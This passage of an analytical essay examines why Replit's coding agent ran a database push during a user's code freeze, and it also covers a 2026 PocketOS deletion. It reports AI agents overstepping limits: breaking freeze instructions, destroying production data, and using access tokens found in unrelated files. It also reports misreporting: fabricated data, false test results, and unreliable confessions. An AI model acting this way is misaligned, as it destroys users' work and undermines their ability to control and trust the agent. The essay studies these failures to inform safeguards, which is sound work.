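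The agent's confession may also be partly invented. The command's name, Drizzle's message and the quotations from replit.md are probably genuine, because the agent could copy them from its session record. Its explanation of how the command, the empty queries and the data loss were connected is much less reliable.

The published messages best fit an earlier loss, but they don't rule out a false alarm. In either case, part of the agent's account was wrong.

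The timing of the push is also unclear. The agent wrote that Lemkin immediately said "No" and "Stop" when it ran the push, but that it was too late. If so, he was at the keyboard at the time. Tianzhou (2026), in *How to Prevent an AI Agent From Dropping Your Production Database*, puts the push at 4:26 a.m. but gives no time zone. If that time came from a server set to Coordinated Universal Time, as many are, it was 9:26 p.m. the previous day in California. The push could then have caused the empty database the agent reported the next day, but not the earlier empty database it gave as its reason for pushing.

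An investigator could answer most of these questions from Replit's record of the agent's commands and their output, which would show every push, when it ran, and whether the tool printed a warning. The project's package.json would show whether the script used the force option, and earlier versions of the schema file would show whether a push had anything to remove. The saved checkpoints would narrow down when the records disappeared, because at least one of them still had the data. If the database server logged its statements, the log would identify the one that removed the records, whether it came from a push, a test or something else. To confirm a false alarm, the investigator would also need the queries that came back empty and evidence that the rows were still there when the agent ran them.

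Tianzhou argues that the record of what ran should come from the system that ran it, not the agent. He writes for Bytebase, which sells software that keeps such records, but this case supports his argument. Analytics India Magazine refers to the agent's "own logs", but the screenshots Lemkin published show only chat messages. The most useful missing evidence is the output of the push the agent confessed to, because if it reads "No changes detected", something else emptied the database.

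## Why did the agent act against the instruction?

The agent's own explanation, that it "panicked instead of thinking", deserves very little weight. Nobody has published the records that would settle the question. The rule was probably in the text the model was working from, but had too little influence once the database looked broken. The agent may also have lost some of what Lemkin had told it, but this is unlikely to be the full explanation, because he tried to impose another freeze two days later and the agent broke it in their first exchange of the day.

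### What the confession is worth

The agent changed its account when Lemkin accused it. Its earliest message, as PC Gamer transcribes it, suggested only that "something happened between then and now that cleared the data". After Lemkin asked a leading question, which Tom's Hardware quotes, the agent took the blame in nearly his own words. It may have checked its record of commands between the two messages, which would make the admission more credible. But a model that was just agreeing with an angry user could have given the same answer.

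Several of the agent's other claims were false or inflated. It was wrong about the rollback, and it claimed to have destroyed "months of your work" on a project about nine days old.

Masad said the agent "didn't have access to the proper internal docs", according to TechTarget, which probably explains its error about the rollback. Lemkin suspected that the agent had either made up its answer or not known about the recovery options, Nolan reports. Both can be true, because a language model can write a confident answer without having the facts. Since the agent was confidently wrong about a documented feature of its own platform, its explanation of why it acted against the instruction is weak evidence.

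According to Gil, the agent had already confessed on day seven to being "lazy and deceptive", which is close to what Lemkin was calling it around that time. Goedecke argues in *Do not yell at the language model*, a blog post from the days after the news broke, that this sort of questioning makes further mistakes more likely. A language model continues a conversation plausibly, and its own earlier messages strongly affect what comes next. After several apologies for incompetence, more incompetence is a plausible continuation.

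Goedecke thinks that scolding an agent makes further mistakes more likely, as well as further apologies. If he is right, a week of scolding may have helped cause the deletion. But he has no measurements and is partly guessing how Lemkin treated the agent. His argument explains the wording of the agent's confession more convincingly than it explains why the agent ran the command.

The agent's statement that it "panicked" is almost no help in explaining why it acted. People who break something at work often say they panicked, so a model trained on human writing can produce the phrase whether or not anything like panic occurred. A commenter under the Tom's Hardware article made much the same point. The word would also fit almost any cause, including a forgotten rule or a misunderstood command.

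### How well models explain themselves

Researchers have found models giving false accounts of much simpler things. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, which made the models behind Lemkin's agent, traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One part of the model estimated the size of the answer while another worked out the last digit, and the model combined the two to get 95. But when the researchers asked how it had done the sum, it described the school method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. The model had learned to explain addition from human explanations, separately from learning to add.

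In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025), also at Anthropic, added hints to multiple-choice questions and examined the reasoning that models wrote out before answering. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning only 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1 only 39%. Those models were writing while they worked on the problem, whereas Lemkin's agent was explaining a command it had already run, to someone who had told it what it had done wrong.

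Models have some access to their own workings. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), Lindsey inserted the internal pattern for a concept, such as text in capitals, into a model and asked whether it noticed an injected thought. Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20% of the time under the best settings. Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 (one of the models Lemkin's agent used) did better than older models. But a 20% success rate in an experiment designed to reveal this ability isn't enough to make the agent's "I panicked" a reliable report.

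Replit could investigate the cause without asking the agent. If it kept the text the model received just before the push, it could give the same model that text a few hundred times and count how often the model ran the command. It could then remove one element at a time, such as the report of an empty database or half the chat history, and repeat the test. Any removal that made the push much rarer would point to a cause.

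### Had the instruction dropped out?

A model can only follow an instruction that is in its context, which has a size limit called the context window. According to Replit's documentation, error logs and the results of previous steps can take up some of this space. Lemkin spent about 100 hours with the agent, so its context could not have held everything he had typed.

When a session becomes too long for the model's context window, some agents summarize the older text and continue from the summary, which is called compaction. If the summary leaves out an instruction, the model continues without it.

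Summer Yue, an AI alignment director at Meta, reported a case of this in February 2026. She had connected her email to OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on its user's computer. In her account, which Willison (2026) reproduces, she asked it to suggest emails to archive or delete and added "don't action until I tell you to". This had worked well on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, which lost the instruction, and the agent began clearing out her emails.

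Her screenshot suggests that compaction was only part of the problem, because the loss of her original instruction doesn't explain why the agent continued after three new ones. She told it "Do not do that" at 6:01 p.m., "Stop don't do anything" a minute later, and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03, but it went on issuing commands, one of them labelled "Nuclear option". The software may have held her messages back until the agent finished its current commands, or the model may have received them and carried on. Yue had to run to the computer and shut the agent down there.

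Accounts of the damage differ. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* describes a mass deletion, while the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) says only that the agent "attempted" to delete emails. Windows Central also reports that the agent later admitted violating the director's instructions. That admission is no better evidence than the one Lemkin got, because a model that had lost an instruction could still agree, when the user brought it up, that it had violated it.

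Compressing the chat could have removed a freeze instruction that Lemkin gave there. But he also had directives in replit.md, which compression should not have removed, although the forum complaints suggest that the agent didn't always read the file.

The agent's violation of Lemkin's 20 July freeze is harder to explain as forgetting. The Register quotes him as calling the exchange their "very first talk of the day", so if he had declared the freeze that morning, there was little time for other text to push it out of the agent's context. But he didn't publish the exchange, and he may have been relying on a freeze from an older chat. He reported that the violation came "seconds" after his public post, which doesn't show how long the agent had had the instruction.

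The forum complaint *Replit agent has a serious flaw in over-riding instructions* is stronger evidence, because the user repeated the ban on unconfirmed changes in every prompt, including the one the agent was answering when it changed the code.

### How a rule loses its influence

ZenML's *Decision-Time Guidance for Long-Trajectory Agentic Coding Systems* (2026) summarises a later post in which Replit explained why written rules become less reliable in long sessions. Habits from training can override a rule, especially a wordy or ambiguous one. Models also tend to give more weight to the beginning and end of their context, so instructions in the middle have less effect. As the number of rules grows, it becomes less clear which ones matter for the decision at hand.

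According to ZenML, Replit also found that earlier models would sometimes invent data to pass tasks, or "perform dangerous deletions without user confirmation". Lemkin had complained about both. ZenML's summary doesn't mention his case, but it shows that Replit had seen similar failures elsewhere.

In *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) took tasks that models handled well in a single prompt and revealed the details one message at a time. Performance fell by an average of 39% across 15 models and more than 200,000 simulated conversations. Most of the decline came from inconsistency between runs, and a smaller part came from a drop in the models' best performance. The models often guessed at a complete answer too early and then stuck with the guess. However, the study tested whether models could piece together a request, and a model that does this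 badly might still obey a ban on changes.

Models also tend to miss more instructions when they are given more of them. In *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?* (2025), Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues asked 20 models to write a business report that included up to 500 specified keywords. With 500, even the best model included only 68% of them, and the models tended to favour those near the top of the list. Lemkin's agent probably had far fewer instructions, even counting Replit's own background instructions, but including a word in a report is also much easier than leaving a broken app alone.

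### The pull towards fixing things

The agent could have had the freeze instruction in its context and still gone ahead because an empty database looked like a fault to repair. Fixing faults is most of a coding agent's job. Developers also commonly train coding models by rewarding them for code that passes tests, and a model gets no such reward for stopping to ask permission.

Replit's instructions may have added to this. When the forum user asked why the agent had ignored the ban, it blamed automatic reminders to "work independently for up to 1 hour" and "resolve issues before proceeding". Someone apparently on Replit's staff replied that this was "Partially a hallucination, partially our system instructions", which admits a conflict but doesn't confirm the wording. The exchange took place around the launch of replit.md, so Lemkin's agent was probably working under similar instructions.

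Models don't resolve such conflicts predictably. In *Control Illusion* (2025), Geng, Li and colleagues gave six models pairs of conflicting formatting demands, such as writing in capitals and writing in lower case. One demand was supposed to take priority because it came in the system prompt, the standing instructions from whoever runs the service. The models did not follow it consistently, and often followed one kind of demand over another regardless of which had priority. Lemkin needed his specific ban to override the company's general encouragement to get on with the work, and those results give no reason to think he could rely on that.

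This explanation also fits the agent's other behaviour, since fake data, misreported tests and an unauthorised command could all come from a model that keeps trying to make the app appear to work. However, the account of the empty database comes from the agent, which weakens the explanation. A schema push was also an odd way to restore lost records, though the agent might have tried it if it mistook missing records for missing tables.

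### Did the agent see a change?

The agent may not have thought the rule covered the push. It said it had expected a "safe" operation because of Drizzle's "No changes detected" message, and a ban on changes, read very literally, doesn't forbid a command that changes nothing. This part of its explanation is more believable than its claim that it panicked, because the message was probably genuine.

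However, "safe" doesn't mean "permitted", and the agent never claimed that it had thought the push was permitted. It did refer to "database changes" in the message Hackaday quotes, but only after Lemkin had accused it, so that doesn't show how it had classified the command beforehand. A misunderstanding about database commands also can't explain why it edited code during other freezes, as SaaStr says it did.

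### Every message was a chance to act

Replit had no chat-only mode at the time, so Lemkin had to discuss his plans with an agent that could also carry them out. Each message gave it another opportunity to start work. That would explain why the agent could break a freeze in the first exchange of the day, even without a long session or an emergency.

Replit's documentation advises users to say what they want rather than what to avoid, such as asking for a profile page that is "clean and easy to scan" instead of one that isn't confusing. This advice is harder to apply to a freeze, which asks the agent to do nothing. The nearest positive version is "answer my questions in words". The forum user's standing instruction to discuss each task first was close to that, and it had usually worked.

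Those earlier successes show that a message did not always set the agent to work, which counts against this explanation. They are also weaker evidence of obedience than they seem, since the agent may have had no reason to change anything on those days. The benchmark *Harness-IF* tries to separate compliance from this kind of coincidence. It puts 302 rules in the five places where a coding agent reads its configuration, across 60 multi-turn tasks, and runs code to check 256 of the rules one at a time.

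*Guardrails Beat Guidance* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that random rules improved a coding agent's performance as much as expert-selected rules did. So if an agent works better after a team adds a rules file, the team can't assume that the agent is following the rules.

### Capitals, repetition and newer models

Lemkin used capitals and repeated the instruction. *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs* (Leviathan, Kalman and Matias, 2025) found that sending the whole prompt twice improved accuracy in 47 of 70 comparisons and made it clearly worse in none. The tests measured whether models answered questions correctly, so the benefit may not extend to a ban that must hold throughout a long coding session.

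Replit's experiments suggest that an instruction's position affects how the agent responds to it, and that adding more reminders can make the agent less likely to follow one. According to ZenML, the agent used 15% more tools per loop when Replit moved a short instruction to use several tools at once from the system prompt to the end of the context, where the model would read it just before its next step. But when Replit combined a reminder against fake data with three or more others, the agent followed it less often. ZenML points out that Replit published few other figures, so it is hard to tell how large these effects were. Still, if Lemkin had added a different reminder for every past mistake, as a frustrated user might, the agent could have become less likely to follow his freeze.

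There is less evidence about capitals. In its prompting advice for Claude Opus 4.5, which came out after the incident, Anthropic recommends toning down phrases such as "CRITICAL: You MUST". It warns that the model responds more strongly to the system prompt than its predecessors did, so it may use tools too often. Emphasis evidently has some effect, but this advice is about getting a model to act and doesn't show that capitals can make a model wait.

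Newer models have not eliminated the problem. ZenML reports that Replit expects future models to handle several instructions at once more reliably. But Anthropic said in its February 2026 system card (a safety report) for Claude Opus 4.6 that the model was sometimes too willing to take risky actions without asking. In one case, it found another user's access token and used it to complete a task.

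### Nothing technical stood in the way

These explanations are compatible. The agent could have given too little weight to a rule in the middle of a long context, treated an empty table as an urgent fault and assumed that the push was harmless. Whichever explanations apply, the command could reach live records because the agent had access to the database and nothing required Lemkin's approval. According to 80 Level, Lemkin later asked whether it was OK that there were "NO guardrails to deleting a production database".

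Without a barrier, even rare disobedience was dangerous, though the lack of one doesn't explain why the agent disobeyed. Suppose each command carries an independent 1 in 1,000 chance that an agent breaks a rule. Over 2,000 commands, the chance of at least one breach is 1 − 0.999²⁰⁰⁰, or about 86%. These numbers are invented, and Lemkin's agent seems to have broken his rules far more often. Most breaches would be unwanted edits that a user could undo in a minute, but with a shared database, any breach could empty the live tables. Andrew Cornwall, an analyst at Forrester Research, told TechTarget that software development "should never rely on AI guardrails alone", and he recommended the controls that professional developers already use.

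## Would defining the forbidden verbs have covered what it did?

Lemkin's ban on all changes already covered any push that would empty his tables, and the agent broke that ban. A more specific rule, such as "Do not remove records by any means", would also have covered such a push. But defining the terms would have helped only if the agent hadn't realised that the rule forbade the push, and if the definition gave it the fact it needed to realise this.

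A verb-level definition marks out forbidden acts by defining an action word such as "delete" or "change". It helps settle whether a rule applies to an act, which also depends on what the act did. Whether the agent could have recognised beforehand that the rule applied is a separate question, and depends on what it knew at the time. Whether anything would have stopped the act depends on the software between the agent and the database, however the rule is worded.

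### Vehicles in the park

Legal philosophers have long argued about how far a rule's wording can determine what it covers. In 1958 the philosopher H. L. A. Hart imagined a rule that bans vehicles from a public park. A car is obviously a vehicle, but it is less clear whether bicycles or roller skates are. Hart called the obvious cases the rule's core and the doubtful ones its penumbra. Schauer (2008), in *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park*, thinks Hart almost certainly took the idea from a 1931 American case about whether an aeroplane was a vehicle under a law against moving stolen vehicles between states.

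Hart returned to the park in *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law*, where he wrote that general words have an "open texture", a term the philosopher Friedrich Waismann had used in 1945. General words have clear cases, but new cases keep turning up that share only some features with the clear ones, and the meaning of the word doesn't settle them. Kendrick (2023), in *The Dynamics of Open Texture*, defines a word as open-textured if there is something for which no facts, including facts about how people use the word, determine whether the word applies.

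A more careful definition of "delete" would still have left doubt about what the word covered, because definitions use general words that need interpreting in turn. Hart made the same point about rules of interpretation, which he thought could reduce doubt but never remove it. If Lemkin had defined "delete" as "make a record impossible to recover", the agent would have deleted nothing, because the rollback recovered his records. If he had defined it as "make a record disappear from a table", moving an executive's record from a table of prospects to a table of customers would have counted as deletion, though nobody would have minded.

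Hart gives two reasons why no rule can settle every case in advance. People who make rules can't foresee every combination of facts, and so they haven't decided what they want in every case. Whoever banned vehicles from the park was willing to exclude cars for the sake of peace and quiet, but may never have thought about a child's electric toy car. When one turns up, someone has to choose between the quiet and the child's fun, because the meaning of "vehicle" can't settle a question the rule-maker never considered.

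The fictional people the agent created could have caused Lemkin the same trouble. A rule against removing records would have protected thousands of made-up executives along with the real ones. He might have wanted the agent to delete them, or to leave them alone until he had checked which records were real, but he had no reason to decide before they appeared.

The American legal philosopher Lon Fuller objected that Hart relied too much on words. He imagined some patriots who want to mount a working military truck on a pedestal in the park as a war memorial. Fuller thought nobody could tell whether the rule covered the truck without asking what the rule was for. He also imagined a ban on sleeping in a railway station, meant to keep homeless people from living there, and a tired passenger who nods off while waiting for a late train. Schauer prefers the station example because the passenger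 is undeniably asleep, while one can argue that a truck on a pedestal is no longer a vehicle.

Reading a rule by its purpose would sometimes help a coding agent. An agent that understood that Lemkin wanted to discuss ideas without any work being done would not need a definition of "change" to leave the database alone. But if the agent thought the freeze was meant to keep the app working and then found the database apparently empty, it might use that purpose to justify a repair that the rule's words forbade. A user who can't watch every command is safer with an agent that follows the words and asks when they seem to give a silly result.

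A rule's wording also settles more cases than Fuller allowed. Schauer points out that the truck is a puzzle only because it is a vehicle, and nobody would think a ban on vehicles covered a memorial bed of poppies. Emptying a table of real contacts is as clear a case as driving a car through the park, and anyone who knew that a push had done it would call it deleting the records. So open texture explains very little of what went wrong with Lemkin's database. If the agent misapplied a rule, it was more likely because it didn't know what the command would do.

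### One act, several descriptions

If the push did the damage, as the agent claimed, the agent ran a script that synchronised the database with the schema in the code, and this dropped the tables and destroyed their records. Neither running a script nor synchronising a database sounds like deletion, although here they had that effect.

The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe discussed a similar chain in a passage quoted in *Actions and Other Events* (Pfeifer, 1989). A man moves his arm and so operates a pump, refills a house's water supply and poisons the people inside. Anscombe held that he performs one action with four descriptions, each dependent on wider circumstances, rather than four actions. Davidson takes the same view in a 1963 essay collected in *Essays on Actions and Events* (2001). In his example, Davidson flips a switch, turns on the light, illuminates the room and unknowingly alerts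 a prowler. He has done one thing, which is intentional when described as flipping the switch but not as alerting the prowler.

Alvin Goldman argued in 1970 that these are separate acts. One of his arguments, as Pfeifer presents it, depends on the word "by". John turns on the light by flipping the switch, but he doesn't flip the switch by turning on the light. Goldman thought the relation could not run in only one direction if the two were the same act. Another argument is that the acts have different effects. Pulling a trigger causes a gun to fire, but it sounds wrong to say that killing the victim causes the gun to fire. Similarly, running the script caused the database to drop its tables, but destroying the records did not cause that.

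Each view has odd results, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's discussion of action. Goldman's view implies that a man who pumps water at noon while smiling performs several different pumpings. Anscombe's and Davidson's view implies that the man's arm movement is the same act as the poisoning, yet the movement seems to come before the poisoning and cause it. One possible defence is that this only sounds wrong, just as "a man married his widow" sounds wrong but is true of many men.

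Someone writing rules for an agent doesn't have to choose between these views, because "I only ran a script" is no defence under either. If Anscombe and Davidson are right, running the script and destroying the records were the same act, so a ban on destroying records forbade it. If Goldman is right, they were two acts, one permitted and one forbidden, but the agent did the second by doing the first, so it could have obeyed the ban only by not running the script.

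The views differ on how many things the agent did. The confession that PC Gamer transcribes lists ignoring a directive, running a destructive command and destroying months of work as separate items, but Davidson could count them as one act. The number might matter to someone tallying breaches, but the same data was deleted however the acts are counted.

Anscombe's point about circumstances matters more. In her example, a man pumping water into a house poisons the household only because the water is poisoned. Similarly, whether `npm run db:push` destroys records depends on the state of the code and the database when it runs, so nobody can tell from the command alone whether it will delete them.

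Davidson held that people who act intentionally must know what they are doing under at least one description, but need not know it under every description. His example is a man who presses hard on his pen to make ten carbon copies and can't tell whether he is succeeding. The distinction is useful here whether or not a language model has intentions. The agent could describe its action as "running `npm run db:push`", because it had to produce that text to run the command. It could probably also describe it as "synchronising the schema", because that is what the tool is for. To recognise that the push would drop tables, it would have needed to compare the code with the database or see the tool's plan. To recognise that the push would destroy records, it would also have needed to know that the tables contained some.

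An agent or a simple filter can easily check whether the agent is about to break a rule against a specific command, such as "never run `db:push`". But that rule doesn't cover the same push under another script name, or a test that clears the tables. A rule against an outcome, such as "never destroy records", covers all of them, but the agent can apply it only if it correctly predicts what a command will do.

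### "Delete" and `DELETE`

"Delete" also has a technical meaning narrower than the everyday one. In SQL, `DELETE` removes rows and leaves the table in place. PostgreSQL's documentation page *DROP TABLE* distinguishes this from dropping a table, which removes the table itself. According to 2ndQuadrant's copy of the PostgreSQL documentation page *TRUNCATE*, `TRUNCATE` has the same effect as a `DELETE` with no conditions but is faster because it doesn't scan the rows.

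Take the `executives` table from the earlier example, with its four rows, and suppose that an agent runs just one of these statements:

```sql
DELETE FROM executives;
TRUNCATE executives;
DROP TABLE executives;
UPDATE executives SET name = '', email = '';
```

Any of the first three commands removes all four executives' records, but a ban on the SQL command `DELETE` forbids only one of the three. The `UPDATE` keeps the four rows and their `id` numbers but erases everything useful in them. Whether that counts as removing the records is a case of open texture, because someone could know exactly what happened to the table and still not know whether to call it removal.

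Schauer argues that words such as "speech" and "contract", which have both an ordinary meaning and a legal one, can have a plain meaning in either sense, depending on which community's usage applies. Instructions to a coding agent can likewise be read as ordinary users or as engineers would use the words. A user like Lemkin, who builds apps without writing code, would say that dropping a table full of contacts is plainly deleting them, but to a database engineer `DROP` and `DELETE` are different commands.

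Engineers usually write SQL commands in capitals, which normally distinguishes them from everyday words. But Lemkin used capitals for emphasis, so if he had typed "DO NOT DELETE", he would have meant the everyday word. A language model would probably understand that from the context. Confusing the two meanings is more likely when an engineer turns the rule into a filter that looks for the SQL command `DELETE` and lets a `DROP` through.

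### Seven rules and six acts

The table below shows whether each of seven possible rules would forbid certain actions on an app like Lemkin's, with one database for development and live data. The fatal push drops tables full of records and replaces them with empty ones, as the agent said its push had done. The harmless push adds an optional column. In Neon's demonstration of Replit's agent, for example, the user of a to-do app wants due dates, and the agent adds a column for them to the table of tasks. The test clears the tables before it starts, and an SQL `INSERT` adds the invented people.

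| Rule | Fatal push | Harmless push | Test that resets the database | Inserting invented people | Editing a page | Read-only query |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edits to source code | No | No | No | No | Yes | No |
| No SQL `DELETE` or `UPDATE` | No | No | Only if it uses one of them | No | No | No |
| No removal of records by any means | Yes | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| No altering of tables | Yes, in ordinary English | Yes | Unclear | Unclear | No | No |
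| Nothing irreversible | No, because rollback worked | No | No, if a checkpoint exists | No | No | No |
| No writes to production | Yes, if the shared database counts | Yes, if it counts | Yes, if it counts | Yes, if it counts | No, until the user publishes it | No |
| No change without permission | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

A ban on editing source code would stop the agent from making a harmless change, such as correcting a typo on a page, but would let it empty the database. The ban might still have helped indirectly, because a push has nothing to remove unless the schema in the code differs from the one in the database. If the agent created that difference by editing the schema file during the freeze, obeying the ban would have prevented the loss.

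The ban on SQL `DELETE` and `UPDATE` doesn't cover the push that deleted the database, because dropping a table uses `DROP`, not `DELETE`. The agent also wouldn't have written the `DROP` statement itself, because it would have typed the name of a script and Drizzle would have generated the SQL.

"No removal of records by any means" does best in the table. It forbids both acts that lose data and allows the due-date column. But an agent has to know there are records to remove in order to follow it, and Lemkin's agent said the database already looked empty when it ran the push. If the database was empty, the push didn't break this rule, though an earlier command may have. If it still held records, the agent could have broken the rule while believing it was obeying it.

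A more careful drafter could forbid any command that might remove records, whatever the agent believes the tables contain. That rule would cover deletions the agent didn't expect, but almost any push might remove something if the agent is wrong about the schema. The agent would also have to stop and check before adding a due date.

"Alter" has the same double meaning as "delete". A push that drops tables and creates new ones doesn't have to use SQL's `ALTER TABLE` command, but replacing a full table with an empty one alters it in the ordinary English sense. However, a strict ban on altering tables would also stop the agent from building most features that need to store a new kind of information, and building those features was a large part of what Lemkin was paying for.

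Read strictly, an instruction to do "nothing irreversible" forbids nothing in the table, because rollback worked and the loss was therefore reversible. A user could instead forbid anything the agent believes is irreversible, but the agent said it had expected the push to be safe, and it called the loss irreversible only afterwards. The rule would work better for actions like emailing every customer, which no checkpoint can undo.

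Lemkin's app had only one database. Depending on whether that database counted as production, the rule either forbade all changes to it, including the ones he needed while building the app, or didn't protect it at all. A better definition of "production" would not have helped, because the word separates live data from test data and the app kept both in the same place.

On any ordinary reading, "No change without permission" covers the push that deleted the data. The agent only has to recognise that the push changes something, which is much easier than predicting that it will destroy records. One could still quibble that a push reporting no changes is exempt, but not if it replaces full tables with empty ones.

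The price is that the rule blocks a great deal of harmless work. During a freeze this costs little, because the agent isn't supposed to be working anyway. As a permanent rule it would be tiresome. Suppose an agent proposes 40 changes an hour and its user needs 30 seconds to read each one. The user spends 20 minutes of every hour reading proposals, and will probably start approving them unread. (The numbers are invented, but the temptation is familiar to anyone who has clicked through a cookie notice.)

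In return, the user doesn't have to foresee every case. Hart wrote that legal systems compromise between rules that people can apply for themselves and questions left for an official to settle later. Lemkin's permission clause left the questions for him to settle. He didn't need to decide in advance what to do about fictional executives, because he could decide when the agent proposed to remove them.

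Permission is only useful if the person giving it understands the request. Suppose the agent had asked, "May I run `npm run db:push`? Drizzle reports no changes." Lemkin could reasonably have said yes to what looked like a routine command, without agreeing to the destruction of more than a thousand executives' records. To get meaningful permission, the agent has to describe what the command will do to the data.

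In an article for Bytebase, Tianzhou calls the directive to show all proposed changes "a fine instruction", but argues that the tool should have enforced it. Every schema change would become a migration with a visible before-and-after comparison, and a person would apply it. This would tell users more about what they were approving than a script's name does, although a user who can't read a schema may still need the agent to explain the change.

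### Verb rules the agent may already have had

In April 2025, pliny published *Replit_Agent.md*, which purports to be the system prompt of Replit's agent. The text is unconfirmed, and Replit may have changed its instructions in the almost three months before the incident. If it is genuine and similar wording was still in use in July, Lemkin's agent already had rules about particular verbs.

The text forbids the agent to "alter any database tables". It also forbids "destructive statements such as DELETE or UPDATE" unless the user explicitly requests them. It requires the agent to make migrations through an object-relational mapper (ORM), software that lets a program work with database tables in its own programming language. The text gives Drizzle and Flask-Migrate as examples.

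Taken literally, these instructions conflict, because the main purpose of migrations is to change tables. The sensible reading is that the agent should change tables with a tool such as Drizzle, not with SQL it has written itself. The description of the agent's SQL tool, in the same text, supports this reading because it includes an instruction to use Drizzle or something similar for migrations. On this reading, though, the agent may alter tables if it uses the right tool, and on a typical Replit project `db:push` runs Drizzle.

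An agent with these instructions could have treated the push as the approved way to change a database. That would fit the Replit agent's claim that it had expected a safe operation, though the published messages don't show that it reasoned this way. A stricter reader could object that a push is not a migration, because it skips the file that someone could review. The text doesn't define "migration", so either reading is possible.

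It is also unclear whether the text forbids a push that drops tables. "Such as" makes `DELETE` and `UPDATE` examples rather than a complete list. Hart described people settling doubtful cases by asking whether the new case resembles the clear one closely enough in the ways that matter. Dropping a full table is more destructive than most updates, so it should count as forbidden. But an agent that checked only the SQL it had written would find no destructive statement, because Drizzle writes the `DROP`.

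The SQL tool's description also tells the agent to fix database errors with that tool rather than writing code that drops a table. Whoever wrote this had evidently considered that an agent might drop tables to fix something. If Lemkin's agent pushed because the database looked broken, it did much the same thing by a different method.

Other instructions in the text are clearer. When a user only asks questions, the agent should answer them and take no further action. It should also always use authentic data. Lemkin's agent filled a database with invented people, who are not authentic data under any reasonable definition. If that instruction was in force, the agent broke it even though the wording was clear.

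The text also makes the meaning of "irreversible" less clear. According to the text, the agent cannot perform a rollback, and the user must click a button in the chat. So Lemkin could have undone a fatal push even though the agent could not. If the July prompt included this, the agent had been told about the rollback button but may not have known that the button restored the database. That would be consistent with Masad's explanation that the agent lacked the right documentation.

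### What a definition could add

The best argument for defining the verbs is that a definition could link deletion to commands with innocent-looking names, such as `npm run db:push`. It might specify that deleting includes dropping or truncating a table, running a schema push, and running any test that resets the database. The agent would not have to work out that a push can destroy records, and it would find the command on the list even if it thought the database was empty.

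Prisma recommends a rule of this kind for agents that use its database toolkit. The agent must not run the toolkit's reset command, drop a schema or delete data without explicit confirmation from a person, unless the database is a throwaway one created for the current task. A test that resets the database can therefore run freely on a throwaway copy but needs confirmation anywhere else. Prisma argues that one more exchange with the user is better than losing the data in a table.

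Hart's account of rules also supports a ban on destroying live data. He contrasts the rule against killing with the duty to take reasonable care. A simple rule against killing works because hardly anything outweighs a death, and the exceptions, such as self-defence, are few and fairly easy to describe. "Reasonable care" has to stay vague because what is reasonable varies so much with the situation. Emptying a live table resembles killing in that an agent would rarely have a good reason to do it without asking, so a user loses little by banning it in advance. For everyday use, a narrow ban on destroying records is therefore a better trade-off than Lemkin's ban on all changes.

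However, a definition can only help an agent recognise a forbidden act. Lemkin had forbidden all changes, so his agent didn't need to recognise the push as deletion. The definition might have helped if the agent really thought the push would change nothing, but it wouldn't have helped with the code edits that SaaStr reported during other freezes, because those were clearly changes.

Someone also has to update a list of forbidden commands with each new script that can empty a table, and the agent can create such scripts itself. The list grows, and longer sets of instructions tend to be harder for models to follow.

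None of these wordings would have blocked the command either. Postgres lets only a table's owner, its schema's owner or a superuser drop the table. Replit's agent could set up an app's database itself, so it probably had those rights, though nobody has published the details for Lemkin's project. According to heise, Lemkin warned a few days after the loss that users should be completely sure which data an agent can touch, because it will touch that data and they can't predict what it will do.

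Since August 2025, the month after Lemkin's loss, Prisma's command-line tool has also enforced a version of its recommended rule when it detects that certain AI agents, including Replit's, are running it. Prisma 8 removed the reset command, and the command for updating a development database now stops if a change would destroy data. This account comes from Prisma, which has an interest in making its product sound safe. An agent could still delete the records by sending SQL straight to the database, if its credentials allowed it.

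## Did a rule against destructive commands work better in a later case?

A rule against "destructive/irreversible" commands did not stop a coding agent from deleting the production database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms, in April 2026. The agent afterward quoted the rule and said it had broken the rule. But the rule applied only to Git commands, and the agent had deleted the data through a cloud provider's API, an interface that lets programs send requests to a service. Read literally, the rule did not cover the deletion, unlike Lemkin's rule, which covered what his agent did. A 2026 experiment tested a written rule against destructive actions but was too small to show whether the rule worked.

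### The deletion at PocketOS

On Friday 24 April 2026, the agent, running in Cursor on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine job in PocketOS's staging environment, where developers test changes before customers get them. The company's founder, Jer Crane, described what happened in a post on X the next day, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. According to Crane, the agent hit a credential mismatch and decided to fix it by deleting a storage volume at the cloud provider Railway. It found an API token (a key that lets a program act on an account) in a file unrelated to the task and sent Railway a single `volumeDelete` request. Crane said this took nine seconds. The deletion removed the production database and the backups stored with it. PocketOS had to use a three-month-old copy, and Crane spent Saturday helping customers rebuild their bookings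 from payment records, calendars and emails.

Railway recovered the data. The company keeps "disaster backups" at another site whether or not a customer has set up backups, according to Abdelwahab's post on Railway's blog, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The agent's request had also made the customer's own backups look unavailable in the dashboard. Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, told ABC News that his team restored the data 30 minutes after connecting with Crane (Leib, 2026, *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company*). By then, Crane had waited more than 30 hours for an answer about recovery.

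Railway delayed volume deletions made in its dashboard by 48 hours, so customers could cancel them, but deletions made through its API took effect immediately. In *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a thread on Railway's support forum, an employee explained this difference to another customer, who had lost a volume on 13 April. After the PocketOS deletion, Railway extended the 48-hour delay to the API.

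### The two rules the agent quoted

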